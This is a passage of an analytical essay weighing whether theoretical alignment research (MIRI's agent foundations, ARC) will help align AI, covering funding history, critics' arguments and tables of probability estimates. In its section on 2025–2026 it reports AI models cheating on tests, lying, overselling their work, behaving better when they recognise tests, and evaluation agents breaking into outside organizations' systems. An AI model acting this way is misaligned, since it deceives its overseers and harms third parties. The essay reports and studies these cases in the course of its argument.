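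Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that he was already writing code for parts of it. He also thought many of its problems would eventually come up in MIRI's approach. For example, an idealised reasoner that learns from experience can go wrong in unfamiliar situations, much as a neural network can. Dewey saw some merit in Wei Dai's point, but still found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid and easier to understand than those for MIRI's.

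Christiano was less confident in his approach than Dewey's 75% might suggest. Elsewhere he had described his position on whether it could work as "something like 50-50", and MIRI's as "obviously not". Dewey's figure was for a broader family of approaches, which he was comparing with HRAD. But Dewey's opinion relied heavily on Christiano's writing, so the 75% looks somewhat high to me.

Lowering Dewey's estimate of the chance that other research was more promising would not change the result much. At 50%, with the same assumption of a third, he would have arrived at about 13%. Ignoring the other research entirely would only return him to 20%. To get a much higher estimate, someone has to disagree with his doubts about whether HRAD would apply.

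Wei Dai's other objection does bear on those doubts. He pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment that relied on it, so they might share a blind spot about other kinds of research. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have consulted comparable sceptics from MIRI's side, and two of its advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

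Another participant answered that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew it better. Wei Dai replied by listing others who knew it well, some of whom MIRI later hired. The funder had also noted in 2016 that Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work. This can support either side, since Christiano's background in machine learning did not make him hostile, but the other advisers might have been more favourable if they had known more.

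One commenter gave HRAD better odds than Dewey did, writing only that "my number is higher than 10%". The commenter expected a finished theory to be general enough to provide some insight into early advanced AI, even if the AI's developers had never used the theory, and thought the mathematics of cause and effect already gives a little insight into neural networks this way. The commenter also thought Dewey's own figure justified more funding than he recommended, because as many people as are available should work on a topic with a 10% chance of being essential to humanity's survival.

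"Essential to survival" is a much stronger claim than Dewey's "significantly help", so he could accept the principle without reaching the same conclusion. But he did not explain how his funding recommendation would have changed at 5% or 20%. The commenter suspected that Dewey would have found MIRI's size about right even if it had been half or twice as large. This criticism seems fair to me, because Dewey did not compare the value of a few more HRAD researchers with the value of spending the same money elsewhere.

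Another reply was that HRAD might be useful even if it described only part of an AI system. Programmers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what will eventually happen, to design software in which several processes share the same data. They can specify, for example, that a process waiting for a file will eventually get it. Temporal logic does not describe the rest of the software, such as its interface or use of memory, but it helps prevent a type of mistake that is otherwise hard to avoid. Dewey found the comparison with HRAD interesting. If it is right, he may have been too strict in looking for examples of *complete* descriptions.

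### How the grants grew

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had declined to give in 2016. It gave two main reasons for changing its mind.

The first reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. The funder had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that the funder had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

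The reviewer was one advocate of the kind Dewey had said was missing. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a grant of this size because of one such review, but this one strengthened an existing case. It now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research "has a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It did not put a number on "nontrivial", and its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. The review concerned a theorem that even its discoverers called impractical, so it was better evidence of MIRI's mathematical ability than of HRAD's usefulness for real AI systems.

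MIRI also received $488,994 in July 2018 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations from individuals. This was more than half of what the fund paid out in that round.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI | Its stated view of the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | "strong reservations" |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | still sceptical, but a "nontrivial chance" of great value |
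| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | pros and cons similar to before |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | pros and cons similar to before |

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of its predicted budget. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and the rest came from Open Philanthropy's main funders.

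Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 grant came with a new estimate of success. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before, and that a committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and trusted outside advisers. They looked at material from several organizations, discussed how much more money each could use, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

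A member with no higher opinion of HRAD could still vote to give MIRI more because its staff had grown, the other organizations needed less, or the whole budget was larger. The grants were also for general support, at a time when MIRI's main hopes lay in the private engineering programme it had begun in 2017. The almost ninefold rise in Open Philanthropy's annual support between the 2016 grant and 2020 therefore does not show that anyone's estimate for agent foundations had risen.

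Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. The favourable review of logical induction strengthened that case somewhat, but the short explanations of the later grants contained no further technical evidence. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee and gave the committee's work to two of its regular grantmaking teams.

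### The 2025 call for proposals

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals on many kinds of technical safety research. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) describes 21 research areas, marking some as favourites and others as subject to a high bar. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants could cover anything from computing costs to founding a new research organization.

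*Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* lists two theoretical areas under the heading "Trust from first principles". One is estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is close to what ARC is trying to do. The other is the theoretical study of inductive biases, the kinds of solution that training tends to favour when several would fit the data. The RFP also lists "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which could in principle include agent foundations.

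Such a list shows that a funder considers a topic worth some money, but not how likely the funder thinks research on it is to succeed. The word "moonshot" suggests low odds and a large payoff, and I would not read more into it.

One commenter welcomed the call but regretted how little of it was about making AI do what its developers intend. The commenter did not expect much from the moonshots, but thought estimates of rare misbehaviour could help if developers were willing to train models against them. Christiano's plan for ARC depends on such training. The commenter pointed out that the call did not make it a central requirement, and did not expect researchers to achieve it. A project could therefore meet the funder's aims with a method that works for testing a finished model but fails once training starts to exploit its errors.

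### Whether theory should have had more money

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had bad estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He said these beliefs had controlled funding, but he offered this claim for others to check before he relied on it.

The two errors he alleged would have affected grants for theory differently. A higher probability of ruin makes any plausible solution more valuable, but expecting AI sooner would have counted against MIRI's research, because the 2016 advisers thought it especially unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded within 20 years. If Open Philanthropy had expected AI sooner, it might well have given less money to agent foundations and more to work on neural networks.

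*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, made "a significant mistake" by pushing alignment researchers to adopt the concepts of machine learning. He thinks that science advances mainly through new concepts and that most alignment research no longer aims for them. On this view, funders did more harm by changing researchers' aims than by giving MIRI too little money.

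In August 2026, readers of Ngo's *What just happened* debated what MIRI would have done with more money in 2016. Wei Dai thought the money would have paid for a small team to try to build a self-improving aligned AI, which he considered a serious strategic error. MIRI had stated such a plan around 2013, and he did not recall it clearly retracting the plan until much later. Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still in force in 2016. He also argued that it would have failed safely, because its first step was to solve agent foundations and nobody would have built anything dangerous if that step failed. He added that success would have given MIRI a far better understanding of agents before it decided what to do next.

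Ngo's argument makes the research look safer to fund, but not more likely to succeed. MIRI's later history only partly shows what extra money could have achieved, because after 2017 MIRI placed its main hopes in a different programme from the one Open Philanthropy had reviewed. The 2016 decision also delayed the larger grants by only about a year. If MIRI had received the full $1.5 million a year immediately, it would mainly have had four to six more researchers during that year, in a field where Open Philanthropy's advisers already thought progress was slow.

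## The critics' case that theory will not fit neural networks or will not be needed

Critics of theoretical alignment work make two arguments, which people often treat as one. The first is that a complete description of ideal reasoning will not describe the neural networks that companies train. This lowers P(A|M), the chance that a finished theory applies. The second is that prosaic alignment (aligning AI built with today's machine-learning methods) may work well enough that theory would add little even if it succeeded, which lowers N, the chance that nothing else would have sufficed.

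Someone can accept either argument and reject the other. Dewey accepted a version of both in 2017, when he gave a 25% chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI and a 75% chance that other research was more promising.

Rice and Manheim condense the case for HRAD into a logical formula. HRAD is promising if

(AI safety matters) and (work on machine-learning safety is unlikely to succeed) and (D or S or P)

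Of their four cases, D (deconfusion) is that even an imprecise theory would help, S (precise specification) is that a precise theory is possible and would help, and P (prediction) is that a theory could predict any agent.

Critics who trust today's methods can reject the conclusion without taking a position on D, S or P. Those who doubt that theory will fit real systems have to argue against all three, because any one of them would be enough.

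### Which cases need the theory to fit

| Case for HRAD | Must the theory describe trained networks? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | No | The research may speed up AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Not exactly, but clearer concepts must help with real systems | Imprecise ideas don't carry far enough, and other research also reduces confusion |
| Precise specification | No, if developers build a new kind of system from the theory | Good reasoning may be too messy for a precise theory, or the theory may cost too much to use |
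| Prediction | Yes, including networks that other people trained | The same, and the task is harder |

The fourth case, incidental utility, is not in the formula because it does not claim that HRAD should be a priority. A poor fit between theory and neural networks hardly affects it. Wei Dai, who supports this case for decision theory, has also given the strongest reason against it, which is that a better understanding of reasoning could help people build dangerous AI sooner. He cited that risk as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

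In 2020 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, made an influential argument against the other cases. HRAD studies idealised agents, machine-learning research studies the algorithms that produce networks, and alignment concerns the particular advanced systems those algorithms produce. A theory of ideal agents therefore has to stay informative across two steps, first to the algorithms and then to the systems. Shah thought that only very precise theories, like those in physics, can be built on to that extent, and that MIRI's would always be too imprecise.

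In economics, for example, the first step is to explain trade and markets in terms of individual preferences, and the second is to try to explain inflation and recessions in terms of markets. Rice and Manheim would call a theory precise if it could explain recessions in terms of individual preferences.

A reader of an earlier version of their argument objected to this definition, arguing that every simplification loses something and that a good theory lets people work out how much. Economists know that the model of perfectly rational people is wrong, but they can begin to estimate how wrong, whereas more realistic models of behaviour are often too complicated for that. By this standard, HRAD could be useful without describing any network exactly, provided someone could measure how far a network departs from the ideal, but nobody has a general way to do that yet.

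MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that the complicated parts would not carry over to real systems. If so, critics should not expect logical induction itself to appear in a language model. But a simple idea can influence designers without leaving much evidence, which makes the case for deconfusion hard to refute or support.

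Critics see value in some deconfusion work. One who used Shah's argument said it was valuable to correct the belief that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI. That correction is directly about the systems people build, the critic said, so using it doesn't require a long chain of reasoning. The objection applies to work such as logical uncertainty, which is much less directly connected to those systems.

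Theory has to fit neural networks most closely when it is used to predict their behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. One theorist therefore thought prediction was too ambitious, and that researchers would at least have to restrict the agent's design. But a useful theory could be approximate and cover only the kinds of program that training produces.

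Wentworth, who supports the prediction case, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which predicts how a gas behaves without tracking individual molecules. This goal is more plausible than predicting every detail of every agent, but it still requires trained networks to have simple large-scale regularities, as gases do.

### Is good reasoning simple or messy?

In 2017, Christiano doubted HRAD partly because the details of reasoning well might simply be "messy". If reasoning consists of thousands of special tricks, it may have no short description. A reader of Richard Ngo's recent essays on the history of alignment research similarly expected any physics-like theory of intelligence to need absurd simplifications, and thought that studying human intelligence more closely would be more relevant.

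Ngo replied with examples from the history of science. Before Newton, hardly anyone would have guessed that a law as short as F = ma could explain so much about motion. Darwin, Turing and the founders of expected utility theory also found simple theories of things that had looked hopelessly complicated. He argued that people cannot easily distinguish a messy subject from one they don't yet understand, and that in many fields those who expected no simple theory turned out to be wrong.

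He granted that this was not true of all fields. The famous successes are also a biased sample, because failed searches for simple laws don't become famous. The examples give good reason not to put P(A|M) at zero, but they cannot show that intelligence will be more like motion than like, say, the history of a language. Another participant added that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to trying to find such a theory, while far more effort had gone into optimising deep learning.

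Ngo has moved towards theory. In 2020 he argued that other research, including work on machine learning, could also make people less confused about minds. By 2026, in *What just happened*, he was "excited about agent foundations" as a way to align AI that companies would otherwise build without understanding intelligence. He accepts that Christiano's forecast has held up so far, since AI has come much closer to general intelligence without fundamentally new ideas about what intelligence is. But he disagrees that understanding intelligence would therefore be useless. He thinks Christiano and MIRI both overlooked the possibility of applying that understanding to neural networks, because they assumed its main use would be to build an aligned AI from scratch.

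This changes what the theory has to do. Companies could keep their methods, but the fit to networks would become essential.

### What theory has predicted about trained networks

Agent foundations has produced little that passes this test. Dewey had already made this complaint about AIXI, and logical induction has not led to a widely used method for training or checking a network in the decade since its discovery. One early contributor to agent foundations, whose ideas led to a well-known result on how programs can cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, now sees little connection between the field and the AI that companies are developing, and has called the field "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy.

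Another critic said agent foundations is like string theory because it studies extreme cases that nobody can test. A researcher in the field called this a misconception and said he was trying to develop a theory that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The critic replied that he would like to see some of those predictions. A correct prediction about an existing network would help the theorists' case more than any argument about physics.

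Neighbouring fields have produced a few. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues tested a prediction from computational mechanics, a theory of what an optimal predictor has to remember. They generated strings of symbols with a simple random process that moves between hidden states. An observer who knows the rules of the process, but sees only the symbols, can keep a running estimate of the current state. After each symbol, the estimate changes according to

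new belief in state j ∝ sum over i of (belief in state i) × P(emit the symbol and move to j | state i)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With three hidden states, the observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. For one process they studied, the points that an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol. They looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle. The mapped points reproduced the specific and rather strange fractal that theory had predicted, although the network had been given no information about the hidden states.

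The experiment is limited because the researchers designed the process and so knew the right answer before they looked. Nobody has a comparable list of hidden states for human language, and a model of the whole internet would need an astronomically large one. The result supports the idea that networks keep something like the beliefs of an ideal observer, which is encouraging for Wentworth's work on concepts. But a belief about the state of the world is not a goal, so the result leaves open whether networks have anything like the decision procedures that HRAD describes.

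Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses a different question: which solutions training favours when several fit the data. Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. The theory assigns each solution a number λ, which is smaller when more of the nearby settings work equally well. After n training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

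n × L + λ × log n

where L is the solution's average loss. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 40. The learner prefers the simple solution until about 31,000 examples, then switches to the complicated one. The theory therefore predicts that learning can go through sudden changes.

In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model. The rises and plateaus in λ divided training into stages that matched changes in what the model could do, such as learning common word pairs and, later, completing patterns from earlier in the text. But the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while companies train networks by gradient descent, so the connection is partly empirical. An estimate of λ can suggest that something in the network has changed without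 showing whether the change is dangerous.

These results, like ARC's success with random networks, count against the strong claim that mathematical theory cannot describe trained networks at all. They are much weaker evidence for HRAD, because computational mechanics and singular learning theory are about prediction and learning, while HRAD's hardest questions are about how an agent chooses, reasons about itself and trusts its successors. The fractal is therefore a reason to raise P(A|M) more for a theory of what networks represent than for a theory of ideal decisions.

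Gillen, in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, describes how several theories could each explain part of an AI, so that no single theory would have to describe the whole network. Researchers might understand the AI as an algorithm with parts, one of which passes beliefs to another in a particular format. Infra-Bayesianism might explain what some of the stored information means, and a heuristic argument might explain how one of the parts works. But researchers would still have to find the parts, and ARC could not explain most of the neurons in a network with 432 parameters.

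### Whether prosaic methods could be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guessed in an exchange with Gillen that takeover risk would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job on huge amounts of "prosaic and relatively unenlightened" machine-learning research at the relevant time. He thought this would also take some conceptual work, but not deep understanding.

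If Greenblatt is right, prosaic research could leave far less risk for theory to remove. A theory certain to work and be used could cut takeover risk by 50 percentage points without that research, but by only 5 with it. His 5% assumes excellent work, however, and is not a forecast of what companies will do. If they do the prosaic research badly, much more of the risk will remain.

Gillen doubted that a 90% cut was possible, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. In an invented example, developers use four safeguards that each fail half the time. All four fail at once about 6% of the time if the failures are independent, but could do so 50% of the time if the safeguards share one weakness, such as relying on a model that is secretly uncooperative. Greenblatt's estimate is reasonable only if much of the work is closer to the independent case.

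Gillen also asked why, if a long list of ordinary experiments could solve most of the problem, nobody was already spending a billion dollars on them. Greenblatt answered that much of the work becomes easier once researchers have powerful AI systems to experiment on, and that the work is hard to check or scale up. This is a fair explanation for the delay, but it also means that prosaic alignment, like theory, depends on a great deal of work that people still have to do under a deadline.

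They also disagreed about the goal. Gillen thinks real alignment requires a person to deeply understand intelligence and agency. Greenblatt does not accept that framing and wants to prevent "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI deliberately misleads its testers or does obviously dangerous and unintended things. A safe enough AI could then take over most of the remaining work. If egregious misalignment were prevented, Greenblatt would consider most of the danger gone, though Gillen would still call the problem unsolved.

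Shah defends prosaic work on more general grounds. He thinks the vast majority of the world's progress comes from engineering, broadly defined to include a lot of academic science. He lists several methods that could each make the difference between catastrophe and safety, including monitoring models' written reasoning and limiting the harm an uncooperative model could do.

He also believes that success in complicated situations usually follows an S-shaped curve. On a standard curve of this kind, a small improvement raises the chance of success, p, by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should therefore expect almost nothing from ordinary improvements, which would help a lot if the odds were near 50%.

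Ngo puts the chance of doom below 50%, yet he doubts that many people making small improvements will reliably help. Shah found this combination odd. Ngo explained that engineering might well reduce the risk, but only if people got lucky in some important way, and that it can easily do harm, for example when safety research makes models more capable. He regards agent foundations and research on the inner workings of networks as roughly the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good.

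Shah accepted that any part of the field, including theory, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still thought the expected benefit of prosaic work was substantial. The two therefore disagree less about whether theory will succeed than about how much to trust work with unpredictable effects.

### How each side reads the record of 2025 and 2026

The optimists' best evidence comes from AI companies. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, admits he became nervous during 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits. One AI system sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model to misbehave. Another judges the result.

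By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. After Anthropic added some training examples aimed at reducing harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, the rate of that behaviour in its tests fell to essentially zero. Leike's main lesson was that simple interventions work very well, and none of these interventions required a theory of agency.

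Other researchers became more confident at about the same time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, who had proposed a largely theoretical approach to alignment, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. By that estimate, theory could reduce the risk of extinction by at most 5 to 8 percentage points, though even a 5% risk would justify a lot of research.

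Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because AI improves smoothly and no new model gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Proponents of theory often assume the opposite. *My research agenda in agent foundations* justifies theoretical work by arguing that there may be only one chance to build a safe system. Theory is most valuable if people cannot learn by trial and error, so this disagreement matters more for N than any single test of a current model.

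Several people who accept the good news about current models do not conclude that alignment is solved. Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what current models produce. He calls the alignment of much more capable systems unsolved, and Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks without clear right answers. Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, says in an essay that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he titled it *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

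Leike is optimistic anyway because he thinks people only need to align an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and it can do the rest. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, disagrees in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He expects the work to take many rounds of experiments and says people can't wait for AI to do it for them. He also thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. But his view offers little support for theory, since he does not believe that "all alignment is missing is one clever idea". He wants ways to turn more computing power into honesty, better monitoring and closer attention to what people intend.

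Others dispute the good news itself. Gleave (2025) described deception by AI systems as increasingly visible that year in *AI in 2025*. In April 2026, Greenblatt argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly haven't, mostly on long tasks that are hard to check. In the discussion of the essay, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to its mood but not to any particular claim. Much of the disagreement is evidently about which failures should be called "misaligned".

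The deeper dispute is about what the pessimists should have expected to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives alignment a 50% chance of being easy and thinks a record as good as the one Leike describes would be 90% likely if it is. If they think the record would be 30% likely if alignment is hard, seeing it should raise their estimate that alignment is easy to 75%. If they think it would be 90% likely in either case, their estimate should stay at 50%.

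In a discussion of Hubinger's essay, one pessimist said he expected AI to look great "until it explodes". An optimist answered that a theory that allows any behaviour before the explosion should lose credibility to a rival that correctly predicted the good behaviour more precisely. The pessimist replied that his own view probably made the same predictions. Both points are sound as reasoning about probability. Whether the pessimist's view should lose credibility depends on what he would have predicted in advance, and in 2019 many researchers doubted that AI would understand human values as well as language models now seem to.

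Another reason for caution about the record is that companies keep adjusting their models until the visible problems disappear, so a model will tend to look aligned whether or not it is. Leike's team has looked for one form of this, in which models behave better because they recognise a test. The team removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one company's models, all still weak enough for people to study.

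These statements all came before July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had also breached three real organizations during badly configured tests.

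Pessimists can point out that good audit scores for single models did not prevent the break-ins. Barak had warned in March that alignment research needed to move beyond a model in an isolated conversation to systems with vast numbers of agents. Optimists can answer that this was the kind of failure Garriga-Alonso had in mind, serious enough to notice but not too serious to learn from. The break-ins are a reason to raise N somewhat, but not P(M) or P(A|M), because a failure of prosaic methods does not make the mathematics easier or bring it closer to real networks.

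### The cost of a theory-based design

Even a theory that worked and was needed might go unused if systems built on it took far more time and computing power to develop than competing systems. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion argued that every company might accept a safety measure that adds 1% to training time, but few will accept one that requires 100 times as much computing power and three more years of testing.

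How much delay a company can accept depends on its lead. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the leading company needs 24 months to build a system and is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It can use a method that takes up to 25% longer and still finish first. If five companies are within a month of each other, the leader could lose its place with even a 5% delay. Theory that requires a new, slower-to-build design is therefore most useful when one careful company is far ahead, or when governments impose the same rules on everyone.

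The same participant doubted the objection's premise that the best possible result of agent foundations is an expensive way to build AI. He did not think researchers in the field would agree that this was all they were hoping for. One alternative is Ngo's proposal to use the theory on ordinary networks, since companies would pay only for the extra step of aligning them. Deconfusion could cost even less. If a clearer idea of agency helped developers see that one of two equally expensive designs was dangerous, they could choose the other.

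These replies work best for the kinds of theory that have to fit neural networks. Precise specification is the one kind that does not, and the objection about cost applies most strongly to it because developers would have to replace methods on which they have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

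## The estimates compared, with surveys and prediction markets

Estimates of theory's chances run from about 1% to more than 50%. Much of that range comes from people estimating different events, with different conditions and deadlines. The last seven rows of the table cover the danger that theory would have to remove. The other rows cover theory itself, or alignment work that includes it.

| Who and when | Event | Estimate | Condition | Deadline | Basis |
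|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, about 2013 | MIRI builds an aligned AI | "medium" (Soares later explained this as figures like 1% or 10%) | None | Before others build general AI | Few others were working on it |
| Soares, 2014 | Developers program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI | 5% | None | Advanced AI | Not explained |
| Soares, 2016 | MIRI ensures that the first general AI designs are easy to align | Above 1% | None | First general AI | Personal judgement |
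| Dewey, 2017 | HRAD applies to early advanced AI | 25% | None stated | Early advanced AI | No past case of such a theory helping |
| Dewey, 2017 | HRAD significantly helps to align AI | About 20% | Mature theory, little other alignment work | When advanced AI becomes possible | The 25%, and few advocates among AI researchers |
| Dewey, 2017 | HRAD significantly helps to align AI | About 10% | Mature theory, reasonable amount of other work | When advanced AI becomes possible | The 20%, lowered because he gave a 75% chance that other research was more promising |
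| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | MIRI's research proves extremely valuable | "nontrivial chance" | None | None | A favourable expert review added to an existing case |
| Shah, 2020 | MIRI's theory is precise enough to build on | He thought it never would be | None | None | The distance from ideal agents to real systems |
| Wentworth, 2021 | His plan works | Above 50% | None | General AI, median 10–15 years away | Gut sense of progress, many possible routes |
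| Wentworth, 2024 | A good outcome by any route | "definitely below 50%" | None | None stated | The rest of the field did not change as he had hoped |
| Kosoy, undated | Researchers have a pretty good theory of deep learning | "more likely than not" | None | Within a decade | Personal judgement |
| MIRI, 2024 | The alignment field progresses fast enough to prevent extinction | "very unlikely" | None | Smarter-than-human AI | Judgement of existing proposals, short timelines |
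| Benson-Tilsen, undated | Some unknown idea solves alignment | Possible, no odds given | None | 50 years | He knows of nobody who has the idea |
| Christiano, 2026 | Explanations of neural networks are tractable to find | "less than 50-50" | None | None | History of mathematics |
| Christiano, 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals | About 10% | None | Broadly superhuman AI | Judgement resting on two bets |
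| Christiano, 2026 | ARC's work over the next few years lowers takeover risk | By about 2% of the risk | None | None stated | The 10%, smaller benefits, and steps given only in words |
| Five MIRI researchers, about 2021 | Failure, by any route | 66%, 70%, 70%, 96%, 98% | None | None stated | Survey answers |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Humanity survives | "0%", rounded | None | None stated | Technical difficulty, and companies ignoring warnings |
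| Wei Dai, 2024 | Doom from alignment failure | About 50% | None | None stated | Personal judgement |
| Greenblatt, undated | Takeover | 50%, falling to 5% | The fall requires very good prosaic research | None stated | Guess |
| Dalrymple, 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 5–8% | No further progress in alignment research | None stated | Revised down from 40–50% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Existing methods break down | 20–30% | None | Broadly superhuman AI | Guess |
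| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover | Something like a coin flip | People build AI as fast and easily as they can | None stated | Personal judgement |

### Two estimates of 10%

Dewey's 10% takes a mature theory for granted, while Christiano's is the chance that ARC reaches its goals at all. Dewey never estimated P(M), the chance that HRAD matures in time, so anyone comparing the two has to assume a value for it and multiply:

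| Assumed P(M) | Calculation | Chance that HRAD matures and significantly helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 0.10 | 1% |
| 30% | 0.30 × 0.10 | 3% |
| 60% | 0.60 × 0.10 | 6% |

The calculation leaves out the help an unfinished theory might give. If an immature HRAD had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of significantly helping, the total in the middle row would be 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 4.4%.

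Christiano's estimate needs the opposite conversion. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that he is convinced success would be transformative for alignment, so he would presumably give a finished theory a high chance of helping. If he put it at 80% (another assumption), the chance that ARC reaches its goals and that this significantly helps would be 8%, compared with 3% for HRAD if P(M) is 30%. The estimates differ much more on whether a finished theory would help, at 80% for ARC and 10% for HRAD. Dewey mostly doubted that the theory would apply to real systems, while Christiano mostly doubts that anyone can complete it.

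### Which disagreements are real

In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forecaster who keeps a database of AI risk estimates wrote that most of the estimates aren't directly comparable, because people define the question differently and attach different caveats. Estimates of the chance that theory solves alignment in time have the same problem. Only Dewey and one reader of his write-up estimated exactly the same event.

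Verbal judgements can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Yudkowsky's "medium" sounded hopeful and Dewey's 10% sounded sceptical, but Soares's explanation of "medium" included 10%. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critic was "really skeptical" of ARC's heuristic arguments because basically all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions". The critic expected people to align neural networks in much the same way. That is a reason to put the chance below 10%, but someone who gives a plan a 10% chance of success also expects it to fail. The critic and Christiano may disagree mainly about whether a one-in-ten chance is worth pursuing.

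Wentworth in 2021 and Yudkowsky a few months later really disagreed about the odds. Different deadlines explain little of the disagreement, since Wentworth and MIRI's researchers had fairly similar forecasts of when general AI would arrive. They differed over how quickly anyone could make progress on the theory. Wentworth has since lowered his estimate below 50%, which narrows the gap by an unknown amount.

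People also disagree about how much danger would remain without theory. Two people might give theory the same chance of solving alignment, whether or not other methods work. But if one puts the risk of takeover without theory at 90% and the other at 6% (invented numbers), the first will value theory fifteen times as much.

### Prediction markets

On Manifold, people bet play money on user-written questions, and the current price serves as a probability. In September 2025, Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* stood at 26%. This is higher than Christiano's 10% despite the earlier deadline, but its conditions are much easier to meet. The question resolves YES if the research leads to a scalable method for eliciting latent knowledge, if it fails but directly inspires a substantial advance elsewhere, or if Christiano publicly says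 something to the effect that it substantially advanced alignment.

The rules don't make clear whether ARC's existing work counts. A technique for verifying models counts if it is the best available in some important respect, and ARC's method beats sampling on wide random networks. But a mathematical success that people don't consider directly applicable to alignment counts as NO. The question's author promised not to bet because they thought the criteria were subjective. Only five people had traded, for a total of 51 units of play money, so a single trader could easily have moved the price. I would give the 26% almost no weight.

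Another market on ARC's work, Manifold's *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem*, had a narrower question. It concerned a problem that Christiano and his colleagues had published. They wanted an estimator that accepts sensible uses of the assumption that things are unrelated until someone finds a connection, but rejects spurious arguments. The market, which had 17 traders, resolved YES in January 2026 after Hilton confirmed that nobody had solved the problem.

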